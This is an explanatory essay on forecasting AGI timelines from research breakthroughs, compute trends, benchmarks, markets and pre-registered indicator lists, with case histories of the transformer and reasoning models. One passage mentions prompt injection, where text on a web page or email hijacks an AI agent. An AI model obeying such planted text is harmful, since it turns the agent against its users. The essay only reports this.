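# Research Breakthroughs as a Sign of Progress toward AGI: How to Spot Them, Size Them and Weigh Them in a Forecast

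## Why forecasters watch AI research

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do essentially all the cognitive work humans can do. A small field of forecasting tries to predict when such a system will arrive. Forecasters usually give a timeline rather than a single date. A timeline is a probability distribution over when AI will reach a stated milestone, for example a 10% chance by 2028, 50% by 2034 and 80% by 2050.

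Forecasters need to say which milestone they mean because people define AGI in different ways, and the predicted dates depend on the definition. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. For full automation of labour, which requires employers to actually use the machines, the median answer was 2116. In early 2026, the forecast on the platform Metaculus was about 2033, using criteria for AGI that were less demanding than many common definitions.

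Nobody can check these timelines against the outcome until AGI arrives, so forecasters look for signs along the way. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) recommends watching four: research breakthroughs, product releases, the deployment of AI across the economy, and trends in financial markets. Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, calls major research advances "perhaps the most direct indicator of progress in AI", but adds that the overall effect of a series of small advances is difficult to appreciate. A forecaster can follow progress by reading the news if it comes mostly from a few large advances, but hardly anybody can gauge it if it comes mostly from hundreds of small ones.

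### From an idea to the economic data

A new method for building AI passes through several stages before it affects a country's output figures. The transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, is an example. Researchers at Google published it in 2017 as a method for machine translation. Others tried it on other kinds of text, found that it kept improving as they made it larger, and paid for bigger training runs. By 2020, OpenAI had trained GPT-3. ChatGPT, the mass-market product, came out in late 2022 and reached 100 million users within two months. In early 2026, more than eight years after the original paper, Sarma and colleagues judged that the aggregate effects of AI were not yet visible in economic statistics.

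These gaps vary considerably in length from one technology to another. When American factories switched to electricity, productivity rose across the sector two to four decades after the first factories made the change. Software spreads over the internet almost at once, and Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that the old lags will hold for AI. They distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely deployed, and when it begins to change society measurably. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

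People often confuse direct indicators with leading ones. An indicator is direct if it is close to the cause of the thing being forecast, and leading if it moves before that thing happens. Share prices can be leading without being direct, because they may climb years before AGI but may also climb because interest rates fell. GDP is neither, at least for forecasting when the capability arrives. Research advances are direct, since they are part of what produces AGI, and they are usually leading too. The exception is a method that a company keeps secret, because outsiders learn of it only when the product appears, if at all. An early sign may also be hard to recognize when it appears. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation, and few readers at the time had reason to revise a forecast about AGI.

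A direct signal can also be unreliable. Sarma and colleagues graded six signals for robustness and gave their top grade to trends in computing power, capital investment and the general shift of forecasts toward earlier dates. Research breakthroughs are not among the six, and they can't be counted in standard units as computing power and money can. But Sarma and colleagues concede that extrapolating a trend "cannot predict discontinuities", by which they mean breakthroughs and plateaus. This is the best argument for watching research despite the difficulty, because a forecaster who relies on trends alone will learn of a change in them only after it has happened.

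### Training compute and software progress

Training compute is one of two quantities that people often use to measure AI progress. It is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that training compute for frontier language models is growing fivefold a year, doubling roughly every five months. Companies get most of that growth by buying more and better chips.

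Research advances AI mainly through software progress, also called algorithmic progress, in which better algorithms or data reduce the training compute needed for a given capability. If a model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train last year and an equally capable one takes a third as much this year, software progress over the year was threefold. Estimates of the annual rate are high but vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year, while Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* allows for ten times or more. Over three years, even the narrower range compounds to anywhere from 8 to 216 times.

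Gains in software multiply gains in compute. Using figures available in 2024, Korinek combined a fourfold yearly increase in compute with a 2.5-fold yearly increase in efficiency and concluded that the "effective" compute behind frontier systems was growing tenfold a year.

Small advances can add up to a large one, even if none of them attracts much attention alone. Ten refinements that each cut the compute requirement by 10% will together cut it by about 65% if the reductions multiply, which is close to a threefold gain in efficiency. Researchers measure the size of a single advance by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have had to grow to match the improvement without the new method.

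### What products, adoption and markets add

A released model contains every advance its developer chose to use, large or small, published or secret. Testing the model therefore measures their combined effect, which nobody can add up from the research papers. This is the main advantage of product releases over research news. Korinek also emphasized using the products oneself, and wrote that there is no good substitute for the experience.

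Benchmarks become less useful as models approach the top score. GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, when the exam appeared in 2020. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, close to the human expert level of about 90%, and many leading models have since scored in the high 80s, so the exam is now barely useful for comparing them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, so that old and new models can be compared even if they never took the same test. On that scale, the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, similar to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI maintains an index based on this approach, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). These scores don't show whether a model scored higher because of a new method, more spending on compute, or tuning to the tests.

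Evidence from deployment arrives more slowly, but it comes from real work, where instructions are vague and mistakes cost money. It can reveal which tasks AI still fails at outside a test. Korinek noticed that doctoral students and assistant professors in economics had taken up generative AI far more than their older colleagues, and often learned of new capabilities by watching them work. This complicates forecasting, because adoption depends on age and habit as well as on what the systems can do. Official statistics add further errors. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) reports that the published figures have understated American growth.

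Financial markets pool the judgement of many people who lose money if they are wrong. Interest rates are especially relevant because they rise when people expect rapid growth. People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save today, and firms that expect their business to grow quickly want to borrow more. The economist Basil Halperin discusses this reasoning in *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines*, an episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast. The largest technology firms spend more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure, which suggests similar expectations. But it is doubtful how much independent information this spending adds. Sarma and colleagues point out that the firms that invest most are often the ones that make the boldest predictions, and that a firm may spend heavily just because it fears that a rival will reach AGI first.

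### Three meanings of "breakthrough"

Korinek's examples of research breakthroughs include AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, two Google DeepMind systems that solved problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad at the level of a silver medallist. People use "breakthrough" for both results like this and the methods behind them, which are different kinds of evidence for a forecaster.

Strictly speaking, a breakthrough is a new method that changes what AI systems can do, or how cheaply developers can train them, by far more than a typical advance does. The transformer is the standard example. A small advance on its own often improves training efficiency by less than a factor of two.

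An AI achievement is a notable result that an AI system produces. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about the distribution of prime numbers that had been unsolved for 167 years. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge found the proof while working with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

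An achievement like proving the Riemann Hypothesis shows a forecaster what an existing system can do. It may involve no new method for building AI, or it may be the first public sign of a method that a company has not published. It can also expose a bad forecast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who notes that a week earlier forecasters still expected a proof around 2035. Yudkowsky expects the methods to carry over to anything with a definite test of success, including the improvement of AI itself. Much of the cognitive work in the definition of AGI has no such test, so how much a forecaster should update depends heavily on how far the methods carry over.

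The last use of the word is for advances that automate AI research. Korinek singled these out as particularly important because they can speed up every later advance. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it called the system "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". This is the developer's description rather than a measurement, and it doesn't specify how much of the work the model did. Sarma and colleagues consider the amount by which AI speeds up AI research to be the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability, and they think frontier laboratories are best placed to track it. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the most concrete near-term milestone that participants named was the ability to write code, often for long stretches without human help.

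A single event can fall under all of these headings. If an AI system discovered a much cheaper way to train AI systems, that would be an achievement, a new method and a case of automated AI research. Each heading is still worth considering separately. The Riemann proof, for instance, is strong evidence about the present level of AI in mathematics but much weaker evidence about how fast training costs will fall next year.

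### How evidence changes a timeline

Suppose a forecaster puts a 40% probability on the hypothesis that AGI arrives by 2032. A laboratory then reports a new training method. The forecaster judges that there was a 30% chance of seeing such a report by now if the hypothesis is true, and a 10% chance if it is false. The report is therefore three times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, and this ratio of three is called the likelihood ratio.

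Out of 100 equally likely possible worlds, AGI arrives by 2032 in 40, and the report appears in 12 of those. The report also appears in 6 of the other 60. So AGI arrives by 2032 in 12 of the 18 worlds where the report appears, or 67%. The calculation is shorter in odds. The report is three times as likely to appear if AGI arrives by 2032, so odds of 40 to 60 become 120 to 60, or two to one.

Under this rule, Bayes' theorem, evidence changes a forecast only if it is more likely in one case than the other. A spectacular result that was equally likely either way has a ratio of one, so the forecaster should stay at 40%. The absence of a report is also evidence, though usually weaker. Had no report appeared, the same numbers would have brought the forecaster down to about 34%. Defending the 30% and the 10%, which no research paper supplies, is harder than doing the multiplication.

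Forecasters making such estimates in December 2026 start from a steep trend. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the ECI has risen by 14 points a year since the introduction of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* shows OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leading the index in September with a score of 166. AI systems now help to settle problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than a century. Human researchers still set the agenda and have to make sense of the results, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

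## Naming the breakthroughs to watch for

In the example of the new training method, the forecaster's 30% and 10% are easy to skew after the event. Someone who has just read an exciting announcement may feel that it could only have happened in a world where AGI is near. A sceptic may decide, each time a system masters something, that the decisive gap was always elsewhere. People once treated chess as a test of thinking, and stopped when programs won by searching through enormous numbers of positions. A forecaster can guard against both habits by listing in advance the breakthroughs to watch for, with probabilities for each.

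An entry belongs on the list if it has a deadline, outsiders can tell whether it has happened, and it is much more likely if AGI is near than if it is far off. Suppose a forecaster who gives AGI by 2032 a 40% chance writes down, "By the end of 2027, a company sells an AI system that gets steadily better at a job over a month of doing it." The forecaster thinks this has a 60% chance of happening if AGI arrives by 2032 and a 15% chance if it doesn't. The forecast will then rise to 73% if the system appears, and fall to 24% if the deadline passes without it. An entry such as "a new record on a mathematics benchmark by the end of 2027" would be much less useful. If its chances were 99% with AGI by 2032 and 95% without, a new record would raise the forecast only to 41%.

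The wording of each entry also has to rule out flukes. "An AI writes a published book" was satisfied in 1984, when a program called Racter produced *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a collection of near-nonsense that attracted interest only because a computer had written it. Exams are risky for a similar reason. GPT-4 passed the bar exam in 2023 but could not do a lawyer's job. Entries that describe work people would pay for are harder to satisfy by accident.

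### Ways to draw up a list

Some breakthroughs matter mainly because others depend on them. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposed a way to find these and called them canaries, after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. The organisers choose an event, such as the arrival of human-level AI, and ask experts what stands in its way. Each expert answers only from their own field, so machine-learning researchers describe the limits of the methods they use, and psychologists describe human abilities they find missing in machines. Each limitation becomes a milestone. The experts then draw a map in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows progress on B. A canary is a milestone with many arrows leading out of it, or a bottleneck on the way to something important.

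Cremer and Whittlestone tried this on "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that performs like an average human adult on the main cognitive measures needed for economically relevant tasks. They took their milestones from interviews with 25 experts in several disciplines, but drew the arrows themselves. This gave them three candidate canaries:

- flexible memory, which they expected to unlock continual learning, the ability to keep learning from new experience after training has ended;
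- abstract, separable representations, which let a system hold a role such as "the buyer" and fill it with different people, and on which they expected grammar and mathematical reasoning to depend;
- the ability to work with things that nobody can see directly, such as another person's intentions.

Language models now write grammatical prose and prove hard theorems, yet an outsider could not have identified a moment when they achieved "separable representations". Perhaps the ability formed inside the networks during training, or perhaps the map was wrong and grammar never required it. Either way, this canary gave no usable warning. Cremer and Whittlestone expected mistakes in such maps. They preferred false alarms to missed ones, and suggested a low bar for calling something a canary. That makes sense for a government preparing for harm, but less so for someone forecasting dates, because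 each false alarm shifts the forecast in the wrong direction.

The Forecasting Research Institute chose its questions by how much the answers would change a forecast. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records across many subjects. Each interviewee gave a probability for a distant outcome, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would shift that probability considerably. The interviewee could then imagine that one of these events had occurred and name what to look for next, so the questions formed a tree. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with exact rules for settling them. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely the distant outcome would be if the event did or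 didn't happen.

These estimates give each question a value of information, which depends on both how far an answer could move the forecast and how likely that answer is. Averaged over both possible answers, the 2027 entry about learning on the job would move the forecast by about 22 points, and the 2027 entry about a benchmark record by about 2. A question about a spectacular event that almost certainly won't happen also has a low value, because the forecaster can expect to learn very little from it.

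McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the questions from their interviews with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher for informativeness than all ten platform questions. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). One platform question, a long-running bet on whether a computer will pass the Turing test, scored 0.27% of the maximum. The best interview question, about AI causing deaths on a large scale and governments failing to respond effectively, scored 6.34%.

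The distant outcome in this study was human extinction from AI by 2100, so a forecaster of AGI can reuse its method more safely than its questions. But the evidence for the method is thin. Eight people made the ratings, often very quickly, and they only predicted how they would update their forecasts. Nobody can check those predictions until the questions begin to resolve in 2030.

People with different views may need different lists, because a list drawn up by one group may contain nothing that would change the other group's mind. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* found that forecasters who were worried about AI and forecasters who were sceptical chose largely different questions as the most informative. The worried group cared most about whether researchers could align AI systems with human intentions. The sceptics put little weight on theoretical arguments and wanted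 to see dangerous capabilities demonstrated in the real world.

### What AI researchers said would change their minds

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 about the automation of AI research. They asked which milestones the researchers expected and what evidence would change their minds. Milestones came up in 22 of the interviews.

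| Kind of milestone | Interviews | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coding ability | 8 | 10,000 lines of code, all of them correct |
| Existence proofs, which show that something is possible even if unreliable | 5 | An AI trains a model with 7 billion parameters almost unaided |
| Growth in productivity | 3 | AI companies no longer need human researchers |
| Measured help to researchers | 3 | AI makes researchers ten times as productive |
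| Secrecy | 2 | Companies keep their best models for internal use |

The counts are small and rough, because the researchers invited only 182 people and one researcher sorted the answers into categories alone. The examples are more useful, partly because some have already been reached. The professor who suggested 10,000 correct lines pointed out that a model with this ability could rewrite most of PyTorch, a software library that researchers use to build neural networks. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 1,700 times as long as the professor's 10,000 lines. But Lean could check every step of the proof, and PyTorch has no such checker, so the milestone has been reached in a form that the professor probably did not have in mind.

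Two of the suggestions come close to being good entries. A researcher at a frontier company proposed watching for a time horizon of 40 hours. The time horizon, which the nonprofit METR tracks, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, here 50%. The researcher thought this might take five more doublings at about four months each, in which case it would be reached in spring 2027. A doctoral student proposed that an AI should invent a new approach to post-training, the stage after a model's initial training, and show that it works on a model at the 30-billion scale. The student expected such AI contributions within one or two years. An invention like this would be much more likely if AGI is near than if it is far off, but outsiders might not hear of it. Of the 20 participants who took a clear position, half expected companies to use models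 that can do AI research only internally, and a fifth expected a public release.

Field and colleagues also found that researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through incremental improvement, while academics more often thought it would take conceptual breakthroughs. The company researchers would therefore list thresholds on existing trends, and the academics would list ideas that nobody has had yet.

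### Scoring one list after two years

In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (January 2025), the software entrepreneur Steve Newman listed indicators with dates attached. He published the list weeks after OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model with startlingly high scores in mathematics and programming. He defined AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people at more than 95% of economic activity, including any new jobs. He then described the slowest and fastest futures he could defend, and looked for differences between them that the public could see. He thought the most important difference was probably how much AI speeds up AI research, but doubted that anyone outside the leading laboratories could observe it.

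On the fast path, Newman expected major progress on many of his signs in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026. He also expected at least one breakthrough a year on the scale of reasoning models, compared with one every few years on the slow path. OpenAI had introduced reasoning models in 2024 with o1, which it trained on machine-generated chains of reasoning using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a system for successful attempts. Newman suspected that the next breakthroughs would have to include continual learning and access to knowledge outside the model, such as notes and to-do lists that it writes and revises. Even on the fast path, he could hardly imagine AGI before the end of 2028.

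By December 2026, several of the signs Newman was looking for had clearly appeared. One was sustained progress in reasoning. AI models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and the Riemann proof followed 16 months later. Another was continued geometric growth in spending on data centres. Xinhua (2026), in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, reported that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres. A third was that agents, systems that pursue a goal with little supervision, would stay coherent for hours at a time. Anthropic (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, described how dozens of agents under one researcher wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

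The record is weaker on tasks with no clear right answer, which Newman considered essential. A computer could check the Fermat proof, so that project does not show how well AI handles such tasks. Persuasion is a better test. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. But the researchers could still measure success by the amount raised.

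Newman also expected AI to become harder to fool, but in December 2025 OpenAI conceded that developers would probably never fully solve prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in an email hijacks an agent. Adoption has been slow too. Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) that 16% of US employees used AI at work every day. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37%. Slow adoption counts only mildly against the fast path, because Newman had warned that habit and regulation might hold it back even as the technology advanced quickly.

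Newman hoped to see an unusually large model, preferably before the end of 2025, that was better at many things at once, as GPT-4 was compared with GPT-3.5. No such model appeared in time. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 and was its largest model at that point, was a modest improvement. The leading companies rarely publish the sizes of their models, so outsiders have trouble judging whether such a model appeared in 2026.

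The breakthroughs are the hardest part of the list to score. Models quickly gained access to outside knowledge. In the first half of 2025, OpenAI's Deep Research was already searching the web for many minutes at a time to write a report, and Anthropic's Claude Code was reading through a programmer's files and keeping a to-do list as it worked. Developers achieved this without a new breakthrough, by giving the models tools and training the models to use them. OpenAI did this training with the same reinforcement learning methods it had used for o1.

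Newman didn't specify a test for continual learning, so an optimist and a sceptic could disagree about whether the same AI product has achieved it. His example was an AI that becomes better at selling a particular product over the course of 500 sales pitches. Many AI products save notes from one session and consult them in the next, which may or may not be enough for that kind of improvement.

Progress in 2025 may not have kept up a pace of one breakthrough a year. It is hard to name a method published that year that had as wide an effect as o1, though companies may have kept newer methods secret. A strict scorer would find that most of Newman's signs of capability are at least partly present, but that few of the breakthroughs he thought they required have happened. Newman allowed for something like this in a footnote, where he wrote that steady progress might cross an unseen threshold and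 look like a breakthrough from outside.

### Whether scaling could be enough

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI-safety organisation Redwood Research, pressed this point in the comments on Newman's essay. He thought that developers might only need to scale up existing methods to get AI that could do most of a research engineer's job, and that an AI company's researchers would then be as productive as if they worked ten times faster. He gave this about a 20% chance of happening by January 2027. He thought full automation would probably need something qualitatively new, but the accelerated researchers might find it quickly, and it might seem no more of a breakthrough than running a language model in a loop so that it can act as an agent. If Greenblatt is right, a forecaster who waits for a dramatic new idea could miss the approach of AGI.

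Another commenter objected that AI research is limited by computing power and the judgement to pick the right experiments, not by engineering. The commenter said judgement matters because tricks that work on small models often fail on large ones, and thought AI might therefore double the pace of research at most. Greenblatt replied that engineering makes up most of the labour, and that AI companies seem to value fast, capable engineers about as much as research scientists. He estimated that 50 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each running a quarter of the time, would cost about $400,000 a year, comparable to what these companies pay their staff. The two agreed that they differed on whether scaling could automate the engineering and whether cheap, fast engineering would speed up research very much. METR has measured how much AI tools change the productivity of experienced programmers, but that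 doesn't show whether faster programming speeds up AI research.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people for its 2025 report on the future of AI research, and 76% said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is weaker evidence against Greenblatt than it seems, because he also expected full automation to need new components, and his claim about scaling concerned an earlier stage. Most of the people surveyed were also academics, and when Field and colleagues interviewed both academics and company researchers, the academics saw more obstacles.

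Newman's scorecard supports Greenblatt on one point, since access to outside knowledge arrived through tools and further training, but it doesn't show that continual learning will arrive the same way. A forecaster who is unsure can list both new methods and thresholds on existing trends, such as the 40-hour time horizon. It also helps to write down the probability that AGI arrives without any of the listed methods. If that probability is high, their absence is weak evidence for a long timeline.

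### Counting breakthroughs

The Median Group, a small research organisation, built a forecasting model from its members' list of the major technical insights behind today's AI, which goes back as far as China's Han dynasty. Users guess what percentage of all AI discoveries people have already made, and the model calculates how long the rest will take. According to the group's description, quoted in *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model*, progress comes from accumulating insights that improve what AI can do without using more resources, and computing power alone will not be enough. The model is therefore little use to someone who thinks Greenblatt may be right. The result also depends heavily on the user's guess: with 200 insights found and five more each year, a guess of 80% leaves ten years and a guess of 40% leaves sixty.

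A tally of discoveries can mislead even if all of them are real. Suppose researchers make four discoveries, each half the size of the one before, with shorter and shorter waits between them.

| Year of discovery | Wait (years) | Size | Total so far | Progress per year during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1.50 | 0.50 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| 1.83 | 0.33 | 1/4 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
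| 2.08 | 0.25 | 1/8 | 1.875 | 0.50 |

Progress per year has halved, even though there was one discovery in the first year and three in the following 13 months. Somebody who counts discoveries would conclude that the field is accelerating. If the sizes of the discoveries keep halving, their total size will never reach 2, however many follow.

The count accelerates only because the threshold is low enough to include discoveries one-eighth the size of the first. If the threshold were one-half, the count would reach two in year 1.5 and stop. At one-eighth, it appears to speed up until year 2.08 and then stops abruptly, because the next discovery, about ten weeks later, is only one-sixteenth the size of the first. Whoever is counting may then decide that one-sixteenth is close enough and lower the threshold, which would make the count appear to accelerate again.

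The bar for what counts as a breakthrough can also fall unintentionally. People remember last year's minor advances but have forgotten most of those from the 1990s, so a list compiled from memory will tend to show progress speeding up. A forecaster can fix the bar in advance, but the count will then omit smaller advances, which together may matter more than the ones it includes. To tell whether the field is speeding up, the forecaster needs to record the date of each advance and its size, for example as a compute-equivalent gain.

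## Recognising a breakthrough early

Historians can date an advance and judge its size once they know what people built with it. A forecaster has to do both within weeks, from a paper or a product launch, when even the inventors may not know how important their work is. Most researchers now count the transformer and reinforcement learning on chains of thought as breakthroughs, and there is a record of what experts thought of each at the time.

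### The transformer

Before 2017, most translation programs used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. The transformer takes in all the words at once and uses a mechanism called attention to calculate how relevant each word is to the others. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) reported that the transformer beat the best earlier English-to-German system by just over one point on BLEU, a 100-point scale for how closely a machine's translation matches human ones. On English to French, the margin was 0.7 points. The new system also took much less time to train.

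Experts recognised *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) as an important advance in language processing within months. The conference published its three peer reviews of the paper. One reviewer, who had already rebuilt the system, called the work "the talk of the community" and expected it to affect language research almost instantly, but found none of the underlying techniques strikingly novel. Another asked for significance tests and results on long sentences. None of the three mentioned uses outside language. Even the inventors disagreed about how much the transformer could do. When Noam Shazeer proposed that Google replace its search index with one enormous transformer, his co-author Łukasz Kaiser thought the idea was ridiculous.

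Researchers recognised the transformer's importance in stages. In 2018 two transformers, OpenAI's first GPT and Google's BERT, set records on a wide range of language tests, and most language researchers switched to the design. The wider field accepted its importance in about 2020, when GPT-3 learned new tasks from a few examples in its prompt and transformers began to rival older designs at recognising images.

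In 2017, one reviewer pointed out that the transformer removed a "serial training bottleneck". Chips could now process a whole text in parallel, which made it practical to train much larger models. A forecaster would have learned more by asking what the method made practical than by asking how much it raised the BLEU score for translation.

### Reinforcement learning on chains of thought

In 2022 researchers showed that language models answered better when prompted to write out their working first, which is called a chain of thought, and that a model could learn from its own successful attempts. In November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI had a secret project called Q*. The company later renamed the project Strawberry, according to TheWrap's *Is OpenAI’s New ‘o1’ Model The Big Step Forward*, and o1 was its first release.

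OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1 on 12 September. On AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. The scores rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more computing time per problem. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the training data or the amount of compute.

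The Decoder's *Users share initial reactions to OpenAI's new "o1" AI model* described the first reactions as mixed. The mathematician Terence Tao compared working with o1 to advising a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student" (quoted in Willison, 2024). He thought earlier models had been closer to an incompetent one.

A day after the preview version of o1 launched, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported scores on visual puzzles that each require working out a new rule from a few examples. On puzzles that the organisers keep mostly private, o1-preview scored 18%, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 14% and GPT-4o 5%. The organisers stressed that o1 was about level with Claude on the public puzzles while taking some ten times as long, and concluded that AGI still needed new ideas. They could have reached a different conclusion by comparing o1 with GPT-4o,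 from the same company, because o1's score was more than three times as high.

Fourteen weeks later, the organisers were more impressed by o1's successor, o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that o3 had scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much compute. François Chollet, who created the test, said that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating. The jump overstates the progress somewhat, because OpenAI had trained o3 on the public puzzles.

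On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t*, said DeepSeek was the first to publicly match o1, before Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. DeepSeek also published the model's weights and a paper on its training, so outsiders could finally see that a fairly simple method worked, namely reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that month that his company and many others had already made this kind of training a focus in 2024.

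Investors noticed the breakthrough late. After R1's release, Nvidia lost 17% of its value in one day, according to Hugging Face's *Anthropic CEO* (2025), although o1 had already been on sale for four months. Many investors feared that cheaper training would mean fewer chip sales. Nvidia's revenue then grew rapidly, so they had probably drawn the wrong conclusion from a real breakthrough.

| Stage | Transformer | Reinforcement learning on chains of thought |
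|---|---|---|
| First announcement | June 2017 | September 2024 |
| Outsiders can read the method | June 2017 | January 2025 |
| Specialists broadly agree it matters | Late 2018, for language | December 2024 to January 2025 |
| Landmark capability | GPT-3, after 3 years | Gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, after 10 months |

Breakthroughs may now produce results much faster, because companies in 2024 already had large models, chips and customers, and could apply the new training to models they had built. But these two cases don't establish that, because their lags are measured from different points. The transformer's lag starts with the publication of the idea, while o1's starts with a product launch after at least ten months of private work at OpenAI. Measured from the 2022 papers on learning from successful reasoning, Olympiad gold took more than three years, slightly longer than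 the gap between the transformer and GPT-3. Secrecy can therefore make the lag look shorter while giving outsiders less warning.

### Methods that drew praise and faded

At the same 2017 conference, Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton presented *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*. Hinton was already one of the most famous people in AI, and the press covered capsule networks as a possible successor to the standard image-recognition design. A capsule is a group of artificial neurons that represents an object's properties, such as its position and angle, so that a network can check whether the parts of an object fit together. Capsule networks did very well on handwritten digits, but they misclassified 10.6% of small colour photographs, compared with about 3% for the best conventional networks. They were also slow on existing chips, and leading image models did not use them.

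In 2016 DeepMind published the differentiable neural computer in *Nature*. This neural network learned to read from and write to a separate memory, and it could plan routes on the London Underground. It was difficult to train, and the transformer appeared eight months later with a simpler way to access earlier input.

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn a separate mathematical function for each connection, drew similar excitement in April 2024. Their inventors reported high accuracy with few parameters on small scientific problems. Three months later, *KAN or MLP: A Fairer Comparison*, by Runpeng Yu and colleagues, tested them against ordinary networks of equal size and compute. The ordinary networks did better on images, text and audio, and worse only at representing formulas.

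These verdicts are provisional. In January 2017, Shazeer and colleagues published a large "mixture of experts" network, which uses only a few of its parts to process each word. The technique was specialist for years before it became common in leading models, including R1. No leading company has announced a model built on capsules, but a company might build one without announcing it.

A record of breakthroughs alone would make early praise look far more reliable than it is. Suppose 10 of the 210 methods published over some period turn out to be breakthroughs, and experts praised 8 of those 10 at the time. Looking only at the breakthroughs, a forecaster would see that 80% were praised early. But if experts also praised 20 of the other 200 methods, a praised method has only an 8 in 28 chance of being a breakthrough, or 29%. That is still six times the starting chance of about 5%, so praise is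 useful evidence. To measure how useful, the forecaster also has to count the methods that failed, which histories rarely cover.

### The argument over a fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that no event before AGI itself would be so clear that nobody could dismiss it. He began with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10%. Yudkowsky thought the students sitting with the actors were afraid of looking foolish. On his account, a fire alarm gets people out mainly because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so leaving is no longer embarrassing.

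Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that AI would give warning signs but never a clear alarm, because people could always explain a sign away. The first impressive tasks that machines master tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. He thought Deep Blue's win over Garry Kasparov in 1997 mostly showed how far narrow methods could go in chess. He read more into AlphaGo, which used fairly general methods to win at Go, but admitted that nobody could tell from it whether AGI was ten years away.

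He also doubted that experts would see AGI coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he produced one. Most people know less than those working on the leading project, so how hard the problem seems to them is weak evidence of when the project will succeed. Even after a discovery, he wrote, "we still won't know how many more breakthroughs are needed".

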